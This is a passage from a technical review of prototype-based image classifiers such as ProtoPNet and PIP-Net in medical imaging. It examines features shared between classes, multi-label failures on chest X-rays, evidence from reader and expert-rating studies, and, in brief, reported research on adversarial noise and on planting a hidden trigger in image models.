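| Cluster and separation losses, plus a penalty on duplicates within a class | 86.5% | 80.9% |
| The same, with prototypes of different classes pushed apart | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| The same, with prototypes of different classes pulled together | 87.5% | 83.0% |
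| Both branches combined | 88.0% | 83.4% |

Pushing the prototypes apart and pulling them together both improved accuracy, and the two methods differed by only 0.3 points on birds and 0.4 on dogs. On cropped birds, the support branch, which pulls prototypes together, was more accurate with all six backbones, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. On cars, the two branches were nearly equal, and the trivial branch, which pushes prototypes apart, was 0.1 points ahead with one backbone. A developer who chose between such models by accuracy alone would learn almost nothing about how distinct their prototypes are, and would usually pick the model with the closer prototypes.

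Wang and colleagues wanted this closeness to be visible, and argued that the parts shown should help tell classes apart but also "share visually similar features among classes". In a test with five similar-looking species, the support prototypes showed heads and bellies.

In the same test, some of the trivial prototypes for the Laysan albatross and some for the sooty albatross showed the surface of the sea, because both birds often appear in front of it. The two classes had prototypes of the same background even though training had explicitly pushed their prototypes apart. This is only one example, and Wang and colleagues did not count such cases, but it shows that distance in latent space doesn't guarantee a visible difference.

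They also report better interpretability, which they judge mainly by how much of the model's activation falls on the bird. About 64% of the support branch's activation did, compared with 63% for the trivial branch and 49% for the original ProtoPNet. None of their measures tests whether a person could tell the prototypes of two classes apart.

The paper covers only birds, cars and dogs. On mammograms, support prototypes would presumably show the benign and malignant masses that are hardest to tell apart. Seeing these borderline cases side by side might help a radiologist, but one alone would be a poor example of a malignant mass.

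### When diseases occur together

The discussion so far has assumed that each image has one correct class. A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, which creates a more basic problem for the separation loss.

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Patrick Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CheXpert, a collection of 223,414 chest X-rays with 14 labels, using the public code and its default settings. They tested it on the 668 images of the CheXlocalize test set. The macro AUROC, which is the AUC averaged over all labels, was 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. AUCs for individual labels ranged from 0.479 to 0.525. For 13 of the 14 labels, the best available cut-off was zero, so the model classified every image as positive. It classified every image as negative for the remaining label, fracture.

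The labels themselves were learnable. A conventional network trained on the same images averaged 0.911.

Wienholt and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why training does not remove shared features. The first is that separating classes makes little sense when the same region can be evidence for several of them. The reported accuracies imply that an average test image had about 2.5 labels. Some findings occupy the same place, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart).

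Suppose an X-ray shows both cardiomegaly and edema, which is fluid in the lungs. The cluster loss pulls at least one of its patches towards a cardiomegaly prototype because the image shows cardiomegaly, but the separation loss pushes all its patches away from that prototype because the image also shows edema. Wienholt and colleagues think this conflict may drive the network towards trivial solutions.

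The negative weights cause a similar conflict. If an X-ray has four findings and the model has one prototype for each, all scoring 4, ProtoPNet's initial weights give each finding a total of 4 − 0.5 × (4 + 4 + 4) = −2. A model with several labels converts each total into its own probability, here 12%. It would report all four findings as absent, although it matched each of them well. If only one finding were present and the other prototypes scored 0, its total would be 4 and its probability 98%.

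The second hypothesis is that shared features persist because ProtoPNet takes the maximum over locations, which keeps only the best-matching patch for each prototype. Some findings are subtle, spread over a large area or dependent on context. Whether a heart is enlarged, for example, depends on its size relative to the chest. A network restricted to single patches might rely on structures that appear in almost every X-ray, such as ribs, text or medical devices, or give nearly the same score to every image.

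The third hypothesis is that ProtoPNet gives every label the same number of prototypes, however rare the label is. Fractures appeared in only about 0.9% of the test images. If training can't find patches specific to a rare label, that label's prototypes may end up on background patterns. Under both this hypothesis and the second, prototypes would represent features that patients have regardless of diagnosis.

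The results don't show which explanation is right. If co-occurrence were the main cause, one might expect labels that rarely occur with others to do better. "No Finding" should conflict with few other labels, but its AUC was only 0.523. Conflicts between other labels might have lowered its AUC, since all labels share one backbone. But such a uniform failure could also mean that the default settings, developed for birds and cars, didn't work on these images.

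The same paper also reports results for PIP-Net, which has no separation loss but produced meaningful predictions for only two labels, "No Finding" (AUC 0.84) and "Support Devices" (AUC 0.61). For the other 12, the paper lists zero for AUC, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. A model that always predicted "no" would have a specificity of 1, so these zeros probably stand for missing or invalid results.

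Wienholt and colleagues suspect, among other things, that PIP-Net's training recipe made the labels compete until only one could score highly in each image. If so, assuming that classes are mutually exclusive can harm a model even without a separation loss. They note that confirming their explanations for PIP-Net would require targeted experiments, and the same is true of ProtoPNet. One simple experiment would be to train ProtoPNet on the same X-rays with and without the separation loss. They suggest relaxing the separation between findings that occur together, but this would help only if that separation caused the problem.

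## What shared features do to the explanation a clinician sees

Training can leave a prototype network with patches that look the same for benign and malignant masses. The case that this spoils the explanation rests on three premises:

1. The radiologist takes the pattern visible in the patch as the reason for the diagnosis.
2. The pattern is about as common in the other class.
3. The display does not show what made the model prefer one class to the other.

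If all three hold, the radiologist sees a reason that is weak evidence for the diagnosis and didn't determine the model's prediction, though that prediction may still be correct.

The words "about as common" matter because a pattern that occurs in both classes, like the oval outline discussed earlier, can still be a good reason for a prediction if it is more common in one of them.

### How much evidence a matching patch carries

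Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients with a breast mass have cancer, so the probability of cancer before anyone looks at the image is 20%. Two invented signs are equally common in cancer but not in benign masses:

| | Sign A | Sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant masses with the sign | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Benign masses with the sign | 560 of 800 (70%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Probability of cancer if the sign is present | 160 of 720 (22%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

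Sign A barely changes the probability of cancer, while sign B more than triples it. Yet a prototype network can display them identically, each with a high similarity score and the word "malignant". The two signs differ in how often benign masses match the patch, which the standard display doesn't show.

The weight beside the score could in principle carry this information. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats signs as independent, would give a sign that is present a weight equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is 0.13 for sign A and 2.08 for sign B. ProtoPNet's weights are harder to interpret because the last training stage fits hundreds of them together. If several prototypes respond to the same thing, very different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) point to such interchangeable weights in *Birds look like cars* and find it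 unclear whether a user should pay more attention to the similarity score or the weight.

### What the viewer takes the patch to mean

Designers intend the patch to be a reason, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, presents it as one. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends prototypes partly because clinicians often recall typical cases when making judgments.

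Neither paper measured what radiologists conclude from a patch. A sceptical radiologist might use the box to find a region and then judge that region herself. The premise would be false for her, and a shared feature would do little more than waste her time.

A clinician who takes the patch as the reason still has to guess which of its properties matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a way to find out. The researchers trained a ProtoPNet on 200 bird species, then altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of each photograph and measured how much a prototype's similarity score fell at the same location. A large fall means that the score depended heavily on that property.

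The answers often agreed with what a person would guess, but some prototypes were misleading:

- A patch from a spotted catbird looks green. It matched a bird of another species and colour because of the dotted pattern, and hue played no important part.
- A patch with a striking red eye turned out to represent dark and light stripes around the eye. Hue mattered little.
- Four patches of a white pelican look much the same to a person. One depended mainly on shape and contrast, two on hue, and one on texture.

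The researchers chose these examples and did not count how many of the 2,000 prototypes were misleading. Their alterations also overlap somewhat, since smoothing away texture can slightly change a shape.

On a mammogram, a patch might show a round mass with a bright outline and a grainy interior. A radiologist who assumes that the outline produced the match could overestimate or underestimate the strength of the evidence. For example, if the network responded instead to a rare kind of graininess, the match could be stronger evidence than it appears.

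### Whether the deciding difference is visible

In the earlier example, the network classified a benign mass with 57% confidence. Its decision came from a small difference in latent distance that was not necessarily visible in either patch.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann and three colleagues tested this kind of mismatch. They argued that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They looked for failures in both directions, using bird photographs and three backbones.

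**Patches that look alike to people but not to the network.** The researchers picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed all their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality. This leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested them on photographs with and without the compression:

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | No test photographs compressed |
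|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Removing the traces affected only half the species. If accuracy on the other half stayed near 80%, accuracy on the affected half must have dropped to between 10% and 20%. In the examples shown, the best-matching prototype also lost much of its similarity score, although the bird looked the same.

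This comes close to demonstrating the third premise directly. A user would have seen matching birds' heads and taken them as the reason, while much of the decision depended on compression traces that the display didn't highlight. The setting is artificial, though, because the researchers created this shortcut by making the traces predict the species. In a medical classifier, the difference between two look-alike prototypes might be a real but subtle sign of disease.

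Something similar can happen by accident in medicine. The review for radiologists mentions mammography models that learned characteristics of one manufacturer's machines and did worse on images from other manufacturers' machines. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced their own problem, but did not eliminate it, by compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species. Accuracy was about the same with and without compression (75% and 76% for ResNet-18), and the similarity scores became steadier.

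The network can rate two patches as similar when they look different to people. In the other experiment, the researchers added faint noise to bird images to move a prototype's best match to an unrelated part of the bird. In one example, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach better than it had matched the head. The noise changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of its full range.

They tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs per model. At least one prototype moved in 99.5% of photographs with one backbone and 93% with another. Training the network to resist such noise lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

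Noise like this has to be added to a mammogram deliberately, so the rates don't measure how often an ordinary scan produces an absurd match. They do show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance.

Baniecki and Biecek tested how much a model's accuracy depends on its prototype images. They trained ProtoViT, a newer prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise the same 200 bird species. Then they replaced its prototypes with the nearest latent patches from photographs of cars and fine-tuned the model for another ten passes through the training data.

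| Backbone | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The model's explanation for one least auklet, a small seabird, relied on the resemblance between its eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Other matches paired blue feathers with blue bodywork.

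This was deliberate manipulation, and any user would notice a car. A malignant prototype illustrated by a mass that looks just like a benign one would be much harder to notice. If car headlights lowered the best model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, a patch showing such a mass would presumably lower it very little.

In the same paper, Baniecki and Biecek sabotaged PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small marker in a corner of the image would reverse the diagnosis, and trained the models to keep the explanation unchanged. The marker changed between 75% and 91% of the predictions, depending on the dataset and backbone. In one example, the only visible change to the explanation was one additional prototype, which looked plausible.

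All of these experiments involved either an artificial change to the data or an attack on the model. They show that the deciding difference can be invisible, but not how often this happens in a medical model that nobody has tampered with.

### How people without medical training read the explanations

The two main human studies of these networks showed everyday photographs to workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) recruited 950 people, 50 for each of 19 studies of four explanation methods. It tested one of these methods, ProtoPNet, only on birds.

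In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its ProtoPNet explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. They found 73% of the correct predictions convincing, but also 54% of the wrong ones.

These two rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the prediction is right. If a model is right 80% of the time, a participant who finds its explanation convincing should be only about 85% confident in the prediction.

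In another task, participants saw explanations for four species side by side, without the species' names, and had to pick the correct one. With ProtoPNet, they succeeded 54.5% of the time on photographs that the model had classified correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The explanations therefore contained some usable information about the class. Shared features may have contributed to the errors, since two similar species would produce similar matches, and so may participants' unfamiliarity with birds.

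Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with ProtoPNet's scores and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence either way, because the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points.

Davoodi and colleagues criticised *HIVE* for hiding the similarity scores and for using finely graded ratings, which different people may interpret differently. They screened their own workers with a qualification test and used photographs of birds, cars, cats and dogs. In addition to collecting the similarity judgments described earlier, they showed participants the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a relative confidence and a class number, and asked them to guess which class the model had chosen.

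Participants guessed correctly for 96% of the ProtoPNet explanations but only 49% of those from ProtoPool, the model whose classes share prototypes. ProtoPool's display listed three classes for each prototype, which made the result harder to work out.

A participant could have predicted ProtoPNet's decision from the class numbers and confidences alone, without looking at the patches. The 96% result therefore shows that people can follow the arithmetic. It does not establish whether the patches show a good reason for the decision, so it favours class-assigned prototypes less than it first appears to. The task also included only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision.

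Accuracy and ease of use may conflict when a pattern occurs in several classes. ProtoPool's longer list of classes is more accurate, but people find it harder to use. ProtoPNet's single label is easy to follow even when the pattern isn't specific to that class.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest looking at the whole set of top prototypes rather than at individual ones. That would help a user notice one bad match, but it wouldn't help if most of the set showed the same shared feature.

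### What studies with clinicians have tested

The results might not carry over to radiologists, who know far more about masses than Mechanical Turk workers know about warblers. The most relevant clinical evidence comes from *Proto-Caps*, which describes a prototype model for lung nodules. Six radiologists diagnosed nodules with three levels of support: the model's malignancy prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction and scores with a prototype for each attribute.

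The explanations improved the radiologists' accuracy when the model's prediction was correct, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the prediction was wrong. The radiologists still found that the explanations agreed with their own diagnostic criteria.

Shared features could contribute to this pattern, because a benign nodule might match a malignant-looking example very well. But the study did not vary how specific the prototypes were, and any persuasive display might have had the same effect. Six readers are also too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

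Research on other kinds of explanation seems more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that in 24 of 33 assessments, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence. Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance. In one study, example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

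However, more trust is an improvement only when the explanation is trustworthy, and average accuracy can rise even when accuracy falls on the cases the model gets wrong. *Proto-Caps* is useful because it reports results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

Some studies exclude misclassified cases when they evaluate explanations. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compares explanations from two prototype models for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Its human evaluation included only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the ratings. This is a sensible way to compare explanations, but it can't show what happens when a good match supports a wrong diagnosis.

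Radiologists have also rated ProtoPNet explanations of breast lesions in *Human-aligned Deep Learning* and *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*. They can give a patch a high rating for showing a clinically meaningful mass even if half of all benign masses look like it.

None of these studies isolates shared features, and a search found no other reader study that does. A suitable experiment would show clinicians the same images and predictions but vary the prototypes, so that some patches matched mostly malignant cases and others matched both classes. All the patches would need to look equally plausible. Clinicians would then estimate the probability of cancer. Similar estimates for signs like A and B in the table above would be direct evidence of harm.

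Until someone runs such an experiment, the effect on clinicians is an inference. But *GRAPE* (2026), which presents a prototype system for chest X-rays, warns that clinically plausible prototypes may not reflect the model's actual decision boundary, and that clinicians who rely too heavily on similarity maps could anchor their judgment to misleading images.

### Replies to the argument

Doctors routinely use signs that occur in more than one disease. Fever occurs in hundreds of diseases, but a doctor can still sensibly mention it when explaining a diagnosis of malaria, because she knows roughly how common it is in the alternatives and weighs it accordingly. A radiologist can do the same with an oval mass, because she has seen many benign ones.

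This reply works well for findings that radiologists recognise and can name. It works less well for a texture that nobody has studied, because the radiologist doesn't know how often it occurs in benign masses. Even with a familiar finding, she has to avoid being influenced by the label "malignant" beside the patch, and *Proto-Caps* suggests that wrong predictions sometimes influence radiologists.

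A second defence is that the model never relies on one patch, so weak signs can add up to a well-supported diagnosis even if no single prototype distinguishes the classes. This is right if the signs are independent. Each sign like A multiplies the odds of cancer by 8/7, so 16 of them would raise the probability from 20% to about 68%, slightly more than one sign like B would.

But a radiologist who looks at only the top three prototypes would see evidence for a probability of about 27%. The full explanation would be sound, but the part she sees would be far weaker than the model's confidence suggests. It is also doubtful that the prototypes are independent. If all 16 respond to the same bright outline, they amount to one piece of evidence and the probability stays near 22%, even though 16 matching patches would look like much more.

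The most practical response is to show the rival class's prototypes as well, as Pathak and colleagues do. In the 57% example, the radiologist would see a benign patch with a similarity score of 1.79 beside a similar-looking malignant patch with a score of 1.61. She could tell that the classification was close and that the round outline had not decided it.

Some evidence supports this. The review for radiologists suggests that contrastive explanations, which show what would have led to a different prediction, fit human reasoning and may improve clinicians' understanding. In the *HIVE* task that showed four explanations side by side, participants did much better than chance, even without similarity scores. Baniecki and Biecek also had to disguise their sabotage in the explanations for both classes, because the explanation for the rejected diagnosis might otherwise have revealed the marker.

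Showing both classes therefore weakens the third premise but does not remove it. The radiologist learns that the two scores differ by 0.18, but she still can't see which property of the mass produced the difference.

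## How often shared features have been found in medical models

Nobody seems to have directly measured how often shared features occur in medical models. A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no medical model for which researchers had counted the prototypes that match both classes about equally well, or the pairs of benign and malignant prototypes that look alike.

Schlinge and colleagues published code for 22 measures of prototype networks, 13 of them new. Some are suitable for studying shared features because they measure the distance between prototypes of different classes and how well each prototype distinguishes classes. But the team applied the measures to photographs of birds, other animals and cars, not to medical images.

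Medical studies report whether prototypes lie on lesions, whether experts find them relevant or typical of their class, and how often the models are wrong. These results don't measure how often classes share features, but some of them put limits on what that rate could be.

### Whether the prototypes show a finding at all

Pathak and colleagues report the most detailed numbers. They trained and evaluated ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++ on CBIS-DDSM, a mammogram dataset in which experts have marked the lesions and described their type, shape and margin. BRAIxProtoPNet++ is a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from a second network analysing the whole mammogram and takes every prototype from a different training image.

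For each prototype, they looked up the ten training images that matched it best and took a patch of 130 × 130 pixels at the matching location. A prototype is relevant if at least one of the ten patches contains the centre of an ROI. The relevance score is the share of relevant prototypes among all those with a non-zero weight. The other two measures apply only to relevant prototypes. These are the averages over three training runs, with standard deviations:

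| Measure (1 is best) | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.36 ± 0.23 | 0.30 ± 0.07 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| Purity by type of abnormality | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| Class-specific score | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.65 ± 0.08 |

So between 64% and 72% of the prototypes missed the centre of the lesion in all ten images.

Even some of the relevant prototypes may count as relevant only by chance. A patch of this size covers 1.4% of the resized mammogram. If the breast fills half the image, and lesions and patches both fall at random places within it, one patch in 35 would contain the centre of a lesion. A prototype would then have a 25% chance of at least one such patch among ten. This rough calculation assumes one lesion per image and ten independent patches, but it suggests that a relevance of 0.28 to 0.36 is not far above chance.

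The irrelevant prototypes showed things like normal tissue and black background. In ProtoPNet and BRAIxProtoPNet++, all 400 prototypes had non-zero weights, so the irrelevant ones also contributed to the classification. Many of them are probably shared features in the broad sense, because mammograms of both classes contain normal tissue. Pathak and colleagues did not count how often each prototype matched benign and malignant images, so this is an inference. Some kinds of normal tissue could also be more common in breasts with cancer.

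*Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) also compares prototypes with marked regions, in mammograms and in images of colorectal polyps (growths in the bowel). The mean overlap with boxes drawn by physicians, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.25. For two boxes of equal size, this means 40% of each lies inside the other. The standard deviation was 0.29, so the overlap must have varied widely from case to case.

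That is better than in Pathak and colleagues' study, where the overlap for the strongest prototype was only 0.04 to 0.07, though the images and methods differ. But a prototype could lie exactly on a polyp and still show a feature that every kind of polyp has. The researchers tried to link prototypes to written descriptions of polyps, which would have helped show whether the features were specific to one kind, but they found this difficult.

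### Pathologists' ratings of relevance

Results on microscope images of breast tissue depended heavily on the training run. In *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (2024), Choukali, Amirani and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the BreakHis collection. Three pathologists first checked the 1,995 images and found 426 mislabeled, which the researchers removed. The pathologists later rated each prototype from 0 (not relevant at all) to 3 (completely relevant) for the class it was meant to represent.

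Benign prototypes received 64% of the maximum score and malignant ones 55%. When the researchers trained the same network three times, the malignant prototypes scored 4%, 63% and 71%. The rate of sharing in one trained network might therefore be a poor predictor of the rate in another, even with the same design and data.

In a separate test with ten prototypes per class, only two in each class were distinct and the rest were duplicates. All the prototypes for the malignant class were irrelevant, yet accuracy was around 85%.

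Choukali and colleagues suspected that having only two classes was part of the problem. When they trained ProtoPNet on photographs of two albatross species, the prototypes landed on irrelevant parts of the images. When they trained it on 50 bird species, the prototypes for the same two albatrosses were fairly relevant. They think that with few classes, a simple feature such as the background is often enough to tell the classes apart. They based this on a handful of prototypes, but if they are right, results on the usual 200 bird species overstate how well prototype networks work on a typical medical task.

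They then split each class into clusters and trained ProtoPNet to recognise the clusters as separate classes. With two clusters per class, average relevancy rose from 59% to 73% and accuracy from 81% to 88%.

An irrelevant prototype could be a shortcut rather than a shared feature, though, and the pathologists would presumably have given either one a 0.

### What low purity means

Pathak and colleagues call their purity measure specialization. For each relevant prototype, they count how many of its ten patches show the most common type of abnormality and divide by ten. The two types are masses and calcifications (calcium deposits).

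Average purity was between 0.22 and 0.37, so many patches must have missed every ROI. If all ten patches had shown an abnormality, the more common type would have accounted for at least five of them, and purity would have been at least 0.5. Missing every ROI lowers purity just as much as showing the wrong type, so low purity does not by itself show that the prototypes mixed masses with calcifications.

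For example, a prototype with four masses and six patches of normal tissue has a purity of 0.4, as does one with four masses, four calcifications and two patches of normal tissue. The first appears to respond to normal tissue as well as masses, while the second mixes two findings. A developer would want to distinguish these cases but can't do so from the purity score.

The scores for finer categories are also hard to interpret. BRAIxProtoPNet++ scored 0.33 when the patches had to agree on the margin of a mass, but 0.22 when they only had to agree on the type of abnormality. If both scores were averages over the same prototypes, the margin score should not be higher, because any patch that shows a mass with a certain margin also shows a mass. The finer scores probably cover a different selection of prototypes.

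In any case, purity doesn't take into account whether the patches come from benign or malignant cases.

### Whether prototypes belong to the right class

The class-specific score does account for this. Each relevant prototype is assigned the category of finding most common among its patches, for example an oval mass with a sharp margin. It scores 1 if its highest weight goes to the class in which that category is more common, and 0 otherwise. Pathak and colleagues used only categories that occur in both classes, so the score covers only the findings that could be shared features.

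ProtoPNet scored 0.52, which, taken at face value, means that 48% of the prototypes in question counted most for the class in which their typical finding was less common. For these prototypes, a radiologist would see a finding presented as evidence of cancer that was more often benign in this collection, or the reverse.

With two classes, a prototype assigned to a class at random would be right half the time, so a network with random weights would score about 0.5. This is an inference from the measure's definition, as Pathak and colleagues give no chance level. If it is correct, ProtoPNet assigned prototypes to classes no better than chance by this measure.

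PIP-Net's score of 0.65 is higher, but its chance level may be higher too, because it can give classes different numbers of prototypes. If 70% of its prototypes counted toward the malignant class, and 70% belonged to a category that was mostly malignant, random pairing would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The score is also based on weak evidence. Average purity is around 0.3, so a prototype's category may come from only three of its ten patches. If the researchers used the full combinations of type, shape and margin, or their equivalents for calcifications, there were 132 categories for 2,458 training images, or about 19 images per category. In some categories, one or two cases could then decide which class is more common.

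ProtoPNet's prototypes still carry some information about the class, since the model reached an AUC of 77% on these mammograms using only the prototypes' scores. It may have responded to differences that the categories don't capture, such as a texture that distinguishes malignant oval masses from benign ones.

In the same data, an average of about 144 of ProtoPNet's 400 prototypes were relevant. They covered about 16 of the 132 categories, or about nine prototypes per covered category. If the prototypes' classes were effectively random, the chance that all nine in a category belonged to the same class would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. Most of the covered categories would then have both benign and malignant prototypes with the same description.

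This is only suggestive, because the prototypes were probably spread unevenly, the number of relevant prototypes varied greatly between runs, and two masses with the same description can look different. Pathak and colleagues could check it with their existing data by listing the benign and malignant prototypes in each category.

In the only case observed, ProtoPNet matched similar prototypes in both classes for a malignant mammogram. For the same mammogram, BRAIxProtoPNet++'s benign prototypes showed background, and PIP-Net's benign prototypes matched parts of the breast away from the tumour.

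Pathak and colleagues picked the image at random. If only 5% of images produced visible look-alikes, they would have had only a 5% chance of picking one that did. Look-alikes are therefore probably not very rare in this ProtoPNet, but we can't conclude much more from a single image.

### A radiologist's view of class specificity

In *On the Applicability of Prototypical Part Learning in Medical Images*, Carloni, Berti and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet on cropped images of breast masses. The same model later appeared in *Human-aligned Deep Learning*. They showed its prototypes and the images they came from to a radiologist with 16 years of experience. She rated how specific each prototype was to its class on a scale from one to five.

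About 88% of the malignant prototypes were good enough, but only 50% of the benign ones were. The average "sentiment" scores were 4.4 for malignant prototypes and 2.8 for benign ones, described in the thesis as strongly positive and roughly neutral.

Carloni and colleagues think this reflects how radiologists work. A suspicious contour is easy to notice, and it justifies calling the patient back even if it appears in only one of the two views of the breast. To call a mass benign, a radiologist has to examine both views and rule out other explanations, which can't be done from a single patch. Benign prototypes may therefore be particularly likely to show something that malignant masses also have.

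Choukali and colleagues' study was an exception. Its pathologists rated ProtoPNet's benign prototypes somewhat higher than its malignant ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs.

The radiologist's ratings are the closest thing to an expert judgment on shared features, but the low end of the scale was for prototypes that were "generic, not clinically significant", so a prototype with a poor rating could show either normal tissue or a pattern that both classes share. The ratings also came from only one radiologist, and experts disagree. For example, the three pathologists' ratings of benign tissue prototypes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

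The pruning step before the ratings may be more informative. The network started with 20 prototypes per class, and pruning removed nine benign and two malignant ones. If Carloni and colleagues used ProtoPNet's original rule, which removes prototypes whose nearest patches come from mixed classes, then 11 of the 40 prototypes (28%) failed a test of class specificity. This is probably the closest figure to a direct count of shared features for any medical model.

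The true rate could be lower, because some of the 11 may have shown background. It could also be higher, because a prototype could pass with several patches from the wrong class among its nearest ones, depending on the cut-off.

Pruning left 11 benign and 18 malignant prototypes. Half of 11 is not a whole number, so the radiologist probably didn't rate all 11. If the ones she rated were typical, five or six of the original 20 benign prototypes would have passed both pruning and her judgment, compared with about 16 of the 20 malignant ones.

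She also compared 30 test images, half of them benign, with their best-matching prototypes. She judged 20 of the pairs clinically similar. In the other ten, the prototype closest to the image in latent space did not look clinically similar to her. The 20 similar pairs don't show that the prototypes were specific to one class, and the paper does not report how many of the 30 images matched a prototype of the wrong class.

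In one example, a correctly classified malignant mass, only one malignant prototype stood out, with a similarity score of 2.05. The other malignant prototypes shown scored between 0.63 and 0.71, only slightly more than the better of the two benign prototypes, which scored 0.61.

### What wrong predictions reveal

A prototype network's mistakes are evidence that its prototypes respond to the wrong class. This is clearest in PIP-Net, whose scoring sheet can classify a healthy ankle as fractured only if the model detects at least one "fracture" prototype in the X-ray.

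The error rates that Nauta and colleagues report for their four medical PIP-Nets can therefore be read as minimum rates of matches across classes:

| Images | Healthy or benign images classified as diseased | Diseased images classified as healthy or benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 2.3% | 33.0% |
| Bone X-rays | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Hip X-rays | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Ankle X-rays | 22.2% | 23.1% |

At least 22% of the ankle X-rays labelled as having no fracture contained something the model counted as evidence of one. The true share is probably higher, since a correctly classified image can also contain a few prototypes of the other class. However, the 22% may include some images without such evidence, because if all scores were zero, the software may have picked a class by default, and some of those picks would count as errors.

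Not all of these matches are faults. In the X-ray collections, each label applies to a whole examination, usually of several images, and Nauta and colleagues gave every image its examination's label. An image labelled "fracture" might therefore show only intact bone, and a match with a "no fracture" prototype would be reasonable.

ProtoPNet's errors are harder to interpret because every prototype matches every image to some degree. Still, the errors of Carloni and colleagues' model suggest a lot of matching across classes. Its precision of 0.658 and recall of 0.769 imply that it classified about 40% of the benign masses as malignant. For these masses, the malignant prototypes contributed more evidence than the benign ones. The extreme case is the ProtoPNet for chest X-rays, which performed no better than chance.

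Error rates don't show which prototypes caused the errors, or whether a person would see the resemblance. A low error rate also doesn't prove that the prototypes are specific to their classes.

PIP-Net's published numbers can also be used for a narrower count, of the prototypes that count for both classes by design. The network has 768 possible prototypes, each with one weight per class, so a two-class model has 1,536 weights. In the skin model, 92.3% of the weights were zero, which leaves 118 or 119 non-zero weights. Since 119 prototypes had at least one non-zero weight, each must have had exactly one, so none counted for both classes. The same calculation gives no shared prototypes for hips and ankles, and at most one for bone X-rays.

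At most one of the 322 prototypes in the four models is shared between classes, even though PIP-Net allows sharing. Nauta and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from the ones they do report. The lack of sharing makes the displays easy to read, because almost every prototype supports a single diagnosis. But the error rates show that a prototype that counts only for "fracture" can still appear in images without a fracture.

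### What PIP-Net's medical prototypes look like

Nauta and colleagues inspected the prototypes by eye, and a trauma surgeon helped interpret the hip and ankle prototypes. They found that the patches of one prototype generally looked alike and usually had a recognisable meaning. Several exceptions show how difficult it would be to count shared features.

One prototype for abnormal bone X-rays covers various kinds of metal hardware in different parts of the body. The prototype is impure, but this does little harm because any metal counts as abnormal in this dataset.

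Another prototype, for hardware in the hand, matched an X-ray labeled "normal". The image showed metal, so the label was wrong, and an automatic count would have recorded a false match across classes. Such labeling errors can matter a great deal, since the pathologists rejected 21% of the labels in the breast tissue collection.

The ankle model had a prototype for "fracture" that showed casts and splints from follow-up examinations, which should not have been in the data. The prototype also responded to a few images of soft tissue, which every ankle has. If this happened often, it would regularly raise the fracture score of healthy ankles, but Nauta and colleagues don't say how many of those soft-tissue images had fractures.

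The best candidate for a harmful shared feature is in the hip model. One of its two most important fracture prototypes always lies where the head of the thigh bone meets the socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in the patches could be signs of arthritis and bone degeneration, which become more common with age. That would make the pattern a plausible risk factor for fracture. But many older people have worn hips that are not broken, so a doctor who thought the patch showed a fracture would be misled. Nobody has checked how often the prototype appears in hips without fractures.

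The skin model relied on a feature found in only one class. Half of the benign lesion images contained coloured calibration patches, and none of the malignant ones did. Of the model's 119 prototypes, 43 were related to these patches. When the researchers pasted coloured patches into images of malignant lesions, the share classified correctly fell from 67% to 9%.

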